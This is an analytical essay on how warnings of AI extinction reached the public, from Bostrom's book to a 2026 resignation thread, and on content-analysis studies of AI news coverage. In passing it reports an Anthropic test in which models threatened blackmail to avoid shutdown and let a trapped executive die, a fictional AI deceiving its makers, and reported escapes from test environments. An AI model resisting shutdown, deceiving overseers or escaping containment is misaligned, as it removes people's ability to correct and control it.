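In *Superintelligence*, published that summer, Bostrom argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the book took the idea of existential risk from rationalist blogs to the New York Times best-seller list. This was the newspaper's monthly list of science books, where it ranked seventeenth. Who read the book mattered more to its influence than the size of its readership.

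One of those readers was Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. In August he recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. At MIT in October he suggested that national or international regulators should oversee AI, and then said that its developers were "summoning the demon". Reporters led with the second remark. In December a BBC journalist asked Hawking about the new software that helped him speak. Hawking said that simple forms of AI had proved very useful but that full AI could end the human race, and only the second half of his answer made headlines. Many newspapers illustrated such stories with the metal skeleton from *The Terminator*, although Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on AI hating people or having a body.

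In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban gave the argument much more room. He published two essays on superintelligence, together as long as a short book, on Wait But Why, a site he illustrated with stick figures. In his main example, a company builds a program called Turry to write friendly notes in convincing handwriting. Turry becomes superintelligent, kills everyone and goes on producing notes. Urban thus kept Bostrom's point that a machine can be deadly without malice, which headline writers had dropped. He was less careful about timing. He presented a sudden intelligence explosion as if it followed naturally from Kurzweil's smooth curves, a mixture Yudkowsky had complained about in 2007. He also told readers that the median expert expected human-level AI by 2040. That figure came from a survey Bostrom had helped run, and fewer than a third of the researchers invited had replied. Muehlhauser,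 who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guessed that the essays were already among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's book. He agreed with most of what Urban wrote and published a list of corrections to the details.

Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Governments did little. In October 2016, a White House committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy.

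Rich people in the technology industry acted much faster. Musk gave ten million dollars for AI safety research in January 2015. In February Altman praised Bostrom's book on his blog and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By December he and Musk had founded OpenAI with several others, and Transformer says the book helped motivate them. Some people in AI safety had wanted to keep the subject quiet because they feared publicity would start a race. OpenAI's founding suggests their fear was reasonable, though DeepMind was already pursuing the same goal and Altman might have founded a laboratory anyway.

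### Ten weeks in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, so the next round of warnings was about a technology that millions of people had tried.

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories included Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed. Musk had registered an AI company of his own about two weeks before the letter appeared. In the first days pranksters added false names, including Xi Jinping's, which gave reporters a second story. The letter listed loss of control alongside propaganda and lost jobs, which helped it attract signatures but made it hard to say afterwards what the signatories feared. Several researchers whose work the letter cited, including Timnit Gebru, objected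 that it was a distraction from present harms.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March he wrote that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected everyone on Earth to die. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, under an agreement that governments would enforce by air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. Social media users soon focused on the air strikes and paid less attention to the agreement. On 30 March a Fox News reporter read the prediction aloud at a White House briefing, and people laughed. But Transformer reports that John Sherman, a Baltimore video producer who knew nothing about AI, came across the article by chance and now runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction.

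Geoffrey Hinton was harder to laugh at because he had done much of the early work on neural networks. On 1 May The New York Times reported that he had left Google and now partly regretted his life's work. Hinton objected on Twitter the same day to the implication that he had left to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. Many later accounts still described him as a whistleblower.

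On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. Reporters could no longer present the concern as coming only from outside the industry. Sceptics concluded that the companies were advertising the power of their products.

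Politicians responded within days, though not always to what the experts had said. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 remark about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. When reporters asked the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, about the extinction statement, he said the government was looking very carefully at the matter. In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and in November Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. No laboratory adopted the proposed pause. Pollsters also began to ask about extinction. On 14 April Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, asked 2,444 American adults about a pause and about the risk of extinction within ten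 and fifty years, partly to check an earlier YouGov poll.

Sunak's reply is good evidence that the statement reached the top of a government. It is much harder to tell what the letters added to ChatGPT's effect, because officials who had used the program in January had a reason to think about regulating AI before anyone signed the letters.

### AI 2027 and its readers

*AI 2027* gave a month-by-month account of how the harm would happen, which the open letters had left out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI in 2024, published the scenario in April 2025 with four co-authors, including the blogger Scott Alexander. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that automate its own research, each generation speeding up work on the next. In 2027 its staff find signs that the latest system is deceiving them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company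 keeps racing a Chinese rival, and by 2030 the machines have killed nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and people survive, though a small committee ends up with enormous power.

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 for a forecast. The authors described 2027 as a plausible year, not their average expectation, and Kokotajlo's own median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario appeared. He moved it later still over the following months, and in January 2026 The Guardian reported that he had delayed his timeline for humanity's possible destruction.

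The more serious criticism concerned the model behind the dates. AI 2027 extrapolated the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take about a tenth less time than the one before. A physicist who writes as titotal pointed out how strongly this assumption alone affects the forecast. If the first doubling takes five months, the intervals are 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + …, which add up to 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. After 50 months the task length is infinite, whether it started at a minute or a day. The sum has the same form as the argument about computing speed that Chalmers discussed, and the result depends just as heavily on the doublings continuing to shorten. The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model.

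Few of the people who came across the story saw any of this. Several million watched a half-hour film of it that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released on YouTube that July, and the BBC made its own version. The scenario suited video well because it already had characters, dates and a choice of endings. Viewers could follow the plot without knowing which steps rested on data and which on judgement.

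The most senior known reader of AI 2027 was the American vice-president, JD Vance, who told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the United States might ever need to pause AI development. Vance replied that he didn't know, because a pause that China ignored could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. Managers at OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, reason the same way shortly before disaster, yet Vance could take the scenario as a reason to hurry.

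### A best-seller and a documentary

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They claim that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, a condition the title omits. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems through training without designing their aims, so nobody can make sure that a superhuman system wants what its makers intended. They propose an international treaty to stop such development. The Guardian chose the book for its book of the day feature, while the New York Times reviewer found it exasperating.

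The book debuted in the top ten of the New York Times non-fiction lists, a far stronger showing than Bostrom's. These lists rank books by a single week's sales without giving totals, and a pre-order campaign among supporters can concentrate months of sales in the first week. The ranking is therefore better evidence that the book had organised, enthusiastic supporters than that it was widely read.

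*The AI Doc*, a documentary that reached American cinemas in March 2026, followed its director, Daniel Roher, as he prepared to become a father. He asked the heads of AI companies and their critics what sort of world his child would live in. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, though many of the people who watched it will never have seen the film.

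The same article describes how one creator got such numbers. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then reached 10 million views. In one version of Anthropic's test, models could cancel an emergency alert and leave a trapped executive to die, and many did. But Anthropic's researchers had built the situation to leave the models few other options, and no real person was in danger. The new title was a defensible description of that artificial test, but it was misleading about what chatbots do.

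Despite the millions of views, few people took to the streets. At a march on Anthropic's San Francisco office that March, where Soares spoke, Transformer's reporter counted somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred protesters. An AI-generated picture accompanying some of the coverage had shown a dense crowd. Soares and Yudkowsky had more success with one politician, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. They met him in February at their institute's offices in Berkeley, and he later appeared in a popular video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who also features in the documentary's trailer.

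A Substack account in the name of the man accused of attacking Altman's home in April 2026 had discussed the book.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

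Coxon's post spread faster than anything an AI researcher had written before. Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) put it above 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Fortune's journalists used generative AI for their research, so these numbers are worth checking. Other counts support the figure for Coxon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported more than 115 million views on 9 September, paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) gave 169 million by 13 September, and *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030*, on the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức, reported about 171 million within the week. Nearly all the growth therefore came in the first few days. paddo also wrote that Coxon had 28 times Leike's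 views, which implies about 6 million for Leike, close to Fortune's number.

The view count for Sharma's post covers only its first 48 hours, while the count for Leike's covers more than two years. Correcting for this would widen Coxon's lead over Leike. A million views was still enough for Good Morning America to call Sharma's post viral in *Expert at AI company resigns with warning of 'world in peril'* (2026).

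X counts a view whenever a post appears on a user's screen, whether or not the user reads it, and can count the same person several times. The Associated Press nevertheless wrote in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Most reporters quoted him correctly, perhaps because his sentences were short enough to quote whole, but they were less reliable about what kind of statement he was making. Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline, although he told its reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors and was worried that it would have to. Gizmodo, in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, described a prophecy of doom, a word Coxon had called "kind of silly". Kiến Thức said he had spent five years in the industry instead of three, but it also told readers that no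 scientific evidence establishes extinction by 2030. The Associated Press and Axios both left out the hopeful end of the thread, which the Croatian site Dalmacija Danas translated in *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. There Coxon wrote that he was optimistic about cooperation because incidents such as that summer's attack on the AI company Hugging Face had made it easier for American laboratories to agree on a slower pace.

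### From the thread to Congress

American politicians took up the warning at once. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had generally opposed regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg. Within a week two other senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the autumn recess until members had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Over the following months the rhetoric intensified, but Congress made little progress.

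Sanders promised a bill the day after the thread and introduced it on 23 September. Roll Call, in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), described it as progressives opposing one type of AI, while people in industry and government were already calling for a pause. Under the House version, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers would have to stop training and modifying any system that had used at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The bill would also ban superintelligence outright, with up to twenty years in prison for some reckless violations. Sanders's staff are unlikely to have designed a government department in two weeks, and he had met Soares and Yudkowsky seven months earlier, so Coxon probably affected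 the bill's timing and audience more than its contents.

The White House preferred voluntary agreements, and in late September the heads of six large technology companies signed one with President Trump on internal and external safety audits. Coxon kept campaigning, and in October he told the New York City Council that AI companies were being extremely reckless, as the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported in *Cựu nhân viên OpenAI cảnh báo các hãng AI không kiểm soát*.

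In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the next day Yassamin Ansari, a representative from Arizona, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda. By then the press was also covering Coxon himself. At Stanford he called his remaining OpenAI shares "blood money", said he kept them because he liked money, and said he was not sure he had been right to leave, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. After days of ridicule he promised to give the value of the shares to AI safety organisations. On 19 November he joined protesters outside Anthropic's offices, the day after investors had valued the company at $1.5 trillion in its stock-market flotation. "It's a political problem now, not a technical problem," he told a reporter in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). On 4 December the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia,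 Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that companies were still working under the voluntary accord and that neither version of the Sanders bill had got past committee.

### Why Coxon and not Leike or Sharma

One explanation is that the evidence had improved. By September 2026 readers had seen news reports of AI models escaping their makers' control, which they could only imagine in 2024. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth such case in the week Coxon resigned, as The Free Press Journal reports in *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Tegmark, one of Hawking's co-authors in 2014 and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told reporters that problems of control were moving from hypothesis to fact.

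But an earlier warning that summer had the same evidence behind it. In July, just after the first incident, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Although the signatories were more senior than Coxon, politicians reacted far less, by Lichtenberg's account. The incidents alone therefore cannot explain Coxon's success, though they may have been necessary for it.

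The July letter also complicates the second explanation, that colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims their makers intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. He put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called the thread "broadly accurate", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported Hubinger's reply by about half past midnight in San Francisco, a few hours after the thread appeared and before most of the views. His support came early enough to help the post spread, and it gave journalists a second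 source who still worked at the company. The letter's 1,100 signatories had offered support on a much larger scale, but for a cautiously worded policy proposal, which was harder to put in a headline than Hubinger's admission that there was no plan.

Lichtenberg gives most weight to a third explanation, public anger about data centres, the large buildings of computers that AI companies need. Polls by several organisations showed opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, at least 71 per cent of respondents in two national polls opposed having one in their own area, and 77 per cent in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about electricity prices. Local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth around $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. Bentley University and Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI in general had also cooled after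 two years of improvement. Nearly four in ten American adults in their survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, Semafor reported.

This explains why politicians supported Coxon better than it explains why the post spread. A senator with angry voters had little to lose by agreeing with Coxon, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks that disputes over data centres and jobs have increased support for regulation generally. But people who object to a data centre seldom do so because they fear extinction. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes counts about 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November, including roughly 33 restrictive ones that passed, and attributes the results mainly to bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence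 ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, in Tom's Hardware, gives similar reasons. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats the two concerns as separate channels of opposition to the same industry. American electricity prices also would not have led a Croatian reader to Coxon's thread, and public opinion had already turned when the July letter appeared.

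The fourth explanation is an availability cascade, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in 1999. People tend to judge a danger more likely when an example comes easily to mind. If somebody makes a striking claim and others repeat it, the claim becomes easier to recall, seems more plausible and gets repeated more. People with doubts may keep quiet to avoid looking callous or foolish, which makes the agreement seem wider than it is. A small early accident, such as someone famous sharing one post and missing another, can then make an enormous difference to how much attention a claim gets.

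Coxon's numbers fit a cascade, with a huge rise in one day and little growth after the fifth. But almost any popular post would show the same pattern, so the fit proves little. A cascade should also change what people believe, and the evidence for that is weaker. In October 2025, eleven months before Coxon resigned, YouGov found that 53 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, as SmarterArticles notes in *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults a different question for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The two polls aren't directly comparable, because a person who sees a "moderate risk" may still think the outcome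 unlikely. Still, a large part of the public already held the belief before the supposed cascade began. Doubters also kept speaking up afterwards, as Gizmodo's headline shows.

Until then, the public had lacked a sense of urgency about AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. It found that 27 per cent thought humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. Coxon gave people a reason to talk about something many of them already half believed. Even then, they wanted less than he did. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), a poll from later that September, found that Americans favoured slowing AI development but not stopping it.

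Lichtenberg overlooks a simpler difference, in wording, when he calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. Leike wrote that at OpenAI safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint about how one company was run. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. Coxon named two companies and a deadline, and warned of the death of everyone reading. How much each cause contributed is uncertain, but most likely the wording and Hubinger's quick reply made Coxon's post spread, the summer's incidents made it believable, and data centres made it useful to politicians.

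### What a hundred million views are evidence of

A view count would be evidence for Coxon's claim only if true warnings were more likely to spread than false ones. Wording, timing and X's ranking software all affect how far a post spreads, and none of them depends on whether AI will kill anyone. Roko's basilisk spread for years even though hardly anybody accepted the argument behind it.

Even widespread agreement can carry very little information. Economists study this with a model called an information cascade. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person has a private hint that is right two times in three. People announce their opinions in turn, hearing the earlier opinions but not the hints behind them. If the first two people both say "true", the third should too, even if their own hint points to "false", because two hints outweigh one. The same applies to everyone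 after them, even the millionth person. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the process starts again with the next two.

Both members of a deciding pair are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the crowd settles on the wrong answer one time in five, however large it grows. That is better than one person's one-in-three chance of error, but everyone after the deciding pair adds nothing to the crowd's accuracy. Each of them behaves sensibly, yet an observer would be badly mistaken to treat their number as proof.

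Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning just as easily, so the size of the response does not count against Coxon either. Hubinger's reply deserves more weight than millions of reposts because he works with the systems and was not just copying the crowd. But he and Coxon worked at the same company and had read much of the same research, so their views are not fully independent. Their statements are strong evidence that some people building AI are frightened. Whether those people are right depends on how the systems behave and whether anyone can learn to control them, and Coxon's thread contained no new findings on either question.

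## What content analysis shows about the coverage

Researchers use content analysis to learn what reporters normally write about AI, counting how often chosen features appear in a large number of articles. People remember the letters, books and posts that reached mass audiences because they were unusual, so those texts are a poor guide to ordinary coverage.

### How researchers count

Researchers usually collect articles by searching a newspaper database for a phrase, and the phrase they choose affects which articles they find. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) used "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents. It left out the abbreviation "AI" because that produced too many false matches, such as authors' initials, and so it missed any article that never spelled the term out. It covered eight newspapers,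 one quality paper and one tabloid from each of Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States, and found 2,594 articles. The search ended in November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The researchers then need a coding scheme, a list of categories defined clearly enough that different people will classify the same article the same way. Zai and colleagues coded frames, the aspects of AI that an article makes prominent. In their "boon and bane" frame, AI is either humanity's salvation or its downfall. Their other frames cover practical progress and its dangers, economic consequences, scientific uncertainty, ethics, and calls for regulation. An article could contain several frames, and the coders noted who voiced each one.

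Eleven people did this coding, so the researchers had to check that they agreed. Simply counting agreements would overstate the coders' reliability, because coders who guessed would sometimes agree too. With ten categories, for example, two people guessing at random would match about 10 times in 100. If two coders match 73 times in 100, they have 63 more matches than expected by chance, out of a possible 90, which gives a score of 0.7. The coders' score for frames was 0.70. Zai and colleagues considered this satisfactory, though at that level another coder would have classified a fair number of passages differently. A high score also shows only that coders apply the categories in the same way, and the categories themselves may still be bad.

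Human coding is slow, so many researchers give part of the work to software. Zai and colleagues did the analysis both ways and compared the results. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to find 100 topics in the articles and estimate the tone of each. Two of the researchers then matched every topic to a frame using its fifteen most typical words. A topic with words such as "firm", "investor", "boom" and "nvidia" became economic optimism. To find out who was speaking, the team used a second program to pick out names that were the subjects of sentences.

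Both methods found that progress was the most common frame, but they attributed the frames to very different sources. The human coders attributed 62.6 per cent of frames to journalists and 3.2 per cent to politicians, while the software attributed 14.6 per cent to journalists and 32.8 per cent to politicians. Reporters rarely name themselves in their own articles, and a president can be the subject of a sentence without having said anything about AI. A researcher using only the software would have concluded that politicians led the debate, although the human coders found that they hardly took part.

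The two methods also gave different results for tone. Human coders found that most statements about progress and the economy were favourable, while the software found more unfavourable ones. The topic model works from combinations of words and misses much of their context. A report that AI can detect tumours earlier, for instance, is good news but is written largely in negative words. Claims that coverage is mostly negative should therefore be based on people reading some of the articles as well as on word lists.

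### Newspapers and technology magazines before ChatGPT

In 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published an early long-term study of AI coverage, spanning thirty years of the New York Times. They found the coverage optimistic overall, with growing concern in the later years about AI's negative effects, according to *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019).

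To look beyond a single newspaper, Chuan and colleagues sampled 399 articles published in five American papers between January 2009 and September 2018, though the New York Times supplied more than half of the articles they sampled from. About 53 per cent of the sample mentioned at least one benefit of AI, and 48 per cent mentioned at least one risk. Business was the most common main topic, with 143 articles. A threat of any kind was the main topic of only 34, even though the period includes Hawking's article in The Independent, Bostrom's book and Musk's remark about summoning the demon. Nearly two thirds of the sample cited someone from a company, and 29 per cent cited a scientist.

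Newspapers might have been slower to take up these ideas than the technology blogs that had been discussing the Singularity for years. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) comes closest to testing this. The researchers used software to analyse 3,098 articles published from January 2010 to May 2021 (694 from Wired, 701 from Gizmodo, 1,249 from The Guardian and 454 from the New York Times). The program grouped articles with similar vocabulary into 14 clusters, and the researchers named each cluster after its most typical words. When two people classified 210 articles by hand, their classifications matched the program's nine times in ten. The largest cluster, "Robots in Culture", held more than a fifth of the articles, including many about AI in fiction and the arts.

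The technology magazines were slightly more positive than the newspapers. On Nguyen and Hekman's scale of tone, where higher is more positive, Gizmodo averaged 0.32 and Wired 0.08, while The Guardian averaged −0.02 and the New York Times −0.15. Articles within a single outlet typically differed from its average by 0.8 or more, so the outlet was a poor guide to an article's tone. Taken together, the four outlets became more critical over the decade.

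Nguyen and Hekman also searched for words that signal four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and the spread of false information. Over half the articles mentioned at least one. The list had no entry for extinction or loss of control, so an article that explained only Bostrom's argument would have counted as mentioning no risk. The best study of the technology press therefore can't show how often journalists warned of the danger that Good and Yudkowsky described.

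Nguyen and Hekman's content analysis suggests one way ideas may have passed from magazines to newspapers. They counted 1,098 authors, but a handful wrote a large share of the articles. Cade Metz alone wrote close to 200 for Wired and the New York Times, about one in six of the study's articles from those two outlets. When a reporter like him changes jobs, he brings his contacts and his sense of what makes an AI story.

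*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46 per cent of the articles, and the reverse was true in 37 per cent. The most common complaint, found in more than half, was that AI did not work well enough. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned massive job losses. Terms such as "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and then mostly in criticism of people who exaggerated what AI could do. Grand promises about AI were rarer than complaints that it had not lived up to earlier ones.

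Zai and colleagues, using human coders, found similar results for the same years. They classed 277 of 6,841 frames as apocalyptic, about 4 per cent, and 802 as presenting AI as a marvel. About 4 per cent of journalists' own frames were apocalyptic, in line with the average for all speakers. The share was nearly 9 per cent for civil society, a group made up of campaigners, citizens and non-scientific experts, and between 2 and 3 per cent for business people and scientists.

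### Coverage up to 2024

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the largest study to include the period after ChatGPT's release. It covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, identified 16,312 articles that reported harms or risks, summarised each harm in a sentence and sorted the summaries into categories.

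Two of the researchers had developed the categories by reading 1,060 of these summaries. They started with a list that other researchers had compiled from eight government and sixteen company policies. The list had no category for existential risk, so they added one covering extinction, loss of control and AI systems whose aims conflict with human interests. Journalists were therefore already writing about a danger that the list had left out.

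Existential risk appeared in only 7.24 per cent of the articles that reported harms, or about 1,180 articles, which is less than 3 per cent of all the AI articles in the sample. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6 per cent of the articles about harms, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 per cent. Effects on people's thinking and emotions appeared in 14.2 per cent, and dangerous or abusive content in 8.29 per cent. Only environmental risk, at 1.86 per cent, appeared less often than existential risk.

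Existential risk's rank of fifth out of six is uncertain. The researchers dropped six of their twelve categories because GPT-4o was not good enough at recognising them. They kept a category if the model found at least 70 per cent of the cases that people had placed in it. In a few of the categories they kept, human coders judged roughly a third of the model's selections to be wrong, though often plausible. The true share for existential risk could therefore be somewhat higher or lower, and its rank among all twelve is unknown. The researchers could also retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they sought, mainly because of paywalls and missing pages, so the sample leans towards free news.

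Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles about harms, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-leaning outlets. Left-leaning outlets mentioned environmental risk more often, at 2.4 per cent compared with 0.7 per cent. European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned existential risk most often, at about 9 per cent, and African outlets mentioned it least.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same researchers studied coverage from the same period in six countries: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They replaced their own categories with seven from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. GPT-4o agreed much more closely with human coders on this scheme. But the scheme has no separate category for existential risk, and groups extinction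 with ordinary malfunctions under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20.0 per cent of the American articles about harms.

This figure is not comparable with the earlier 7.24 per cent as a measure of attention to extinction, because the category combines two nearly opposite complaints. Right-leaning American outlets wrote about systems so capable that they might wipe out humanity, while left-leaning ones wrote about systems that were not capable enough, such as a chatbot whose safeguards anyone could get round. Allaham and colleagues used broader categories to gain reliability, but as a result they cannot give the share of coverage about extinction alone, which is the number that matters most here.

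### Alarmism or hype?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied technology coverage for two decades, says the months after ChatGPT's release brought a surge of stories about AI doom. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she points to TIME's June 2023 cover, "The End of Humanity", and to a headline about evil superhuman robots rising up like the Terminator. She cites a study of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13 per cent were about positive uses of AI. She also criticises reporters for quoting warnings without explaining that many come from rationalists and effective altruists, whose organisations depend on a few very rich donors.

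Rasmus Nielsen, director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, makes the opposite charge. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, he argues that reporters too often take the industry at its word. In the institute's study of British coverage in 2018, nearly 60 per cent of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and emphasized economics. He acknowledges that some outlets run sensational stories about killer robots but does not think they are typical.

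Vicsek and colleagues' results support Nielsen's point about sources. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 per cent were mainly positive, compared with 12 per cent of those that cited nobody with a stake. Unlike earlier studies, this one counted university scientists as having a stake if they had helped to develop the product. Part of the difference must come from the choice of subject, since reporters will call the company about a product launch and a lawyer about a wrongful arrest. "Uncritical" is also too strong a word for these three newspapers, because the journalist still emphasised the drawbacks in a fifth of the articles that cited only people with a stake.

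Researchers could use the same method to test Weiss-Blatt's complaint about missing context, by coding whether an article about extinction cites only people whose organisations exist to prevent it and whether it mentions who pays them. None of the studies described here did this.

Her claim of a flood is harder to reconcile with the counts. Even after ChatGPT, most articles about AI's harms were about something other than extinction. The finding that 13 per cent of headlines were positive also doesn't mean that the other 87 per cent predicted disaster, because a headline can be neutral or about students cheating. But an average over nearly three years could easily hide a few weeks in May and June 2023 when coverage of extinction was widespread. Nielsen concedes that early research on British headlines about generative AI may be closer to Weiss-Blatt's view, and most of the studies he relies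 on predate it.

The two critics also rely on different evidence. Weiss-Blatt's examples are mostly headlines, covers and unusually popular articles. She reports that a Guardian writer said an article on worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best case, and that an investor's essay about "God-like AI" was the Financial Times's most-read story on the day it was published. Nielsen's evidence comes mostly from whole articles and their sources, with a front-page story counting no more than a short item in the business section.

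Differences in readership could greatly change how much of what people read about AI concerns extinction. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI, 3 of which are about extinction, close to the proportion in the 27-country sample. If every article has the same readership, extinction makes up 3 per cent of what people read about AI. If those three each attract five times as many readers as the others, the share is 15 parts in 112, or 13 per cent. If they attract twenty times as many, as a cover story might, it is 60 parts in 157, or 38 per cent. Someone who mostly sees headlines on social media could then truthfully report seeing many articles about extinction, while someone who reads the technology pages every morning sees mostly product announcements. This remains a guess about how editors and readers behave, since none of the studies weighted articles by their position or readership.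 The fivefold figure comes from a tweet comparing two articles, which its writer later deleted.

The complaints that coverage spreads alarm and that it repeats company claims sometimes apply to the same article. One example is an article that simply passed on the 2023 extinction statement, which the heads of leading AI companies had signed.

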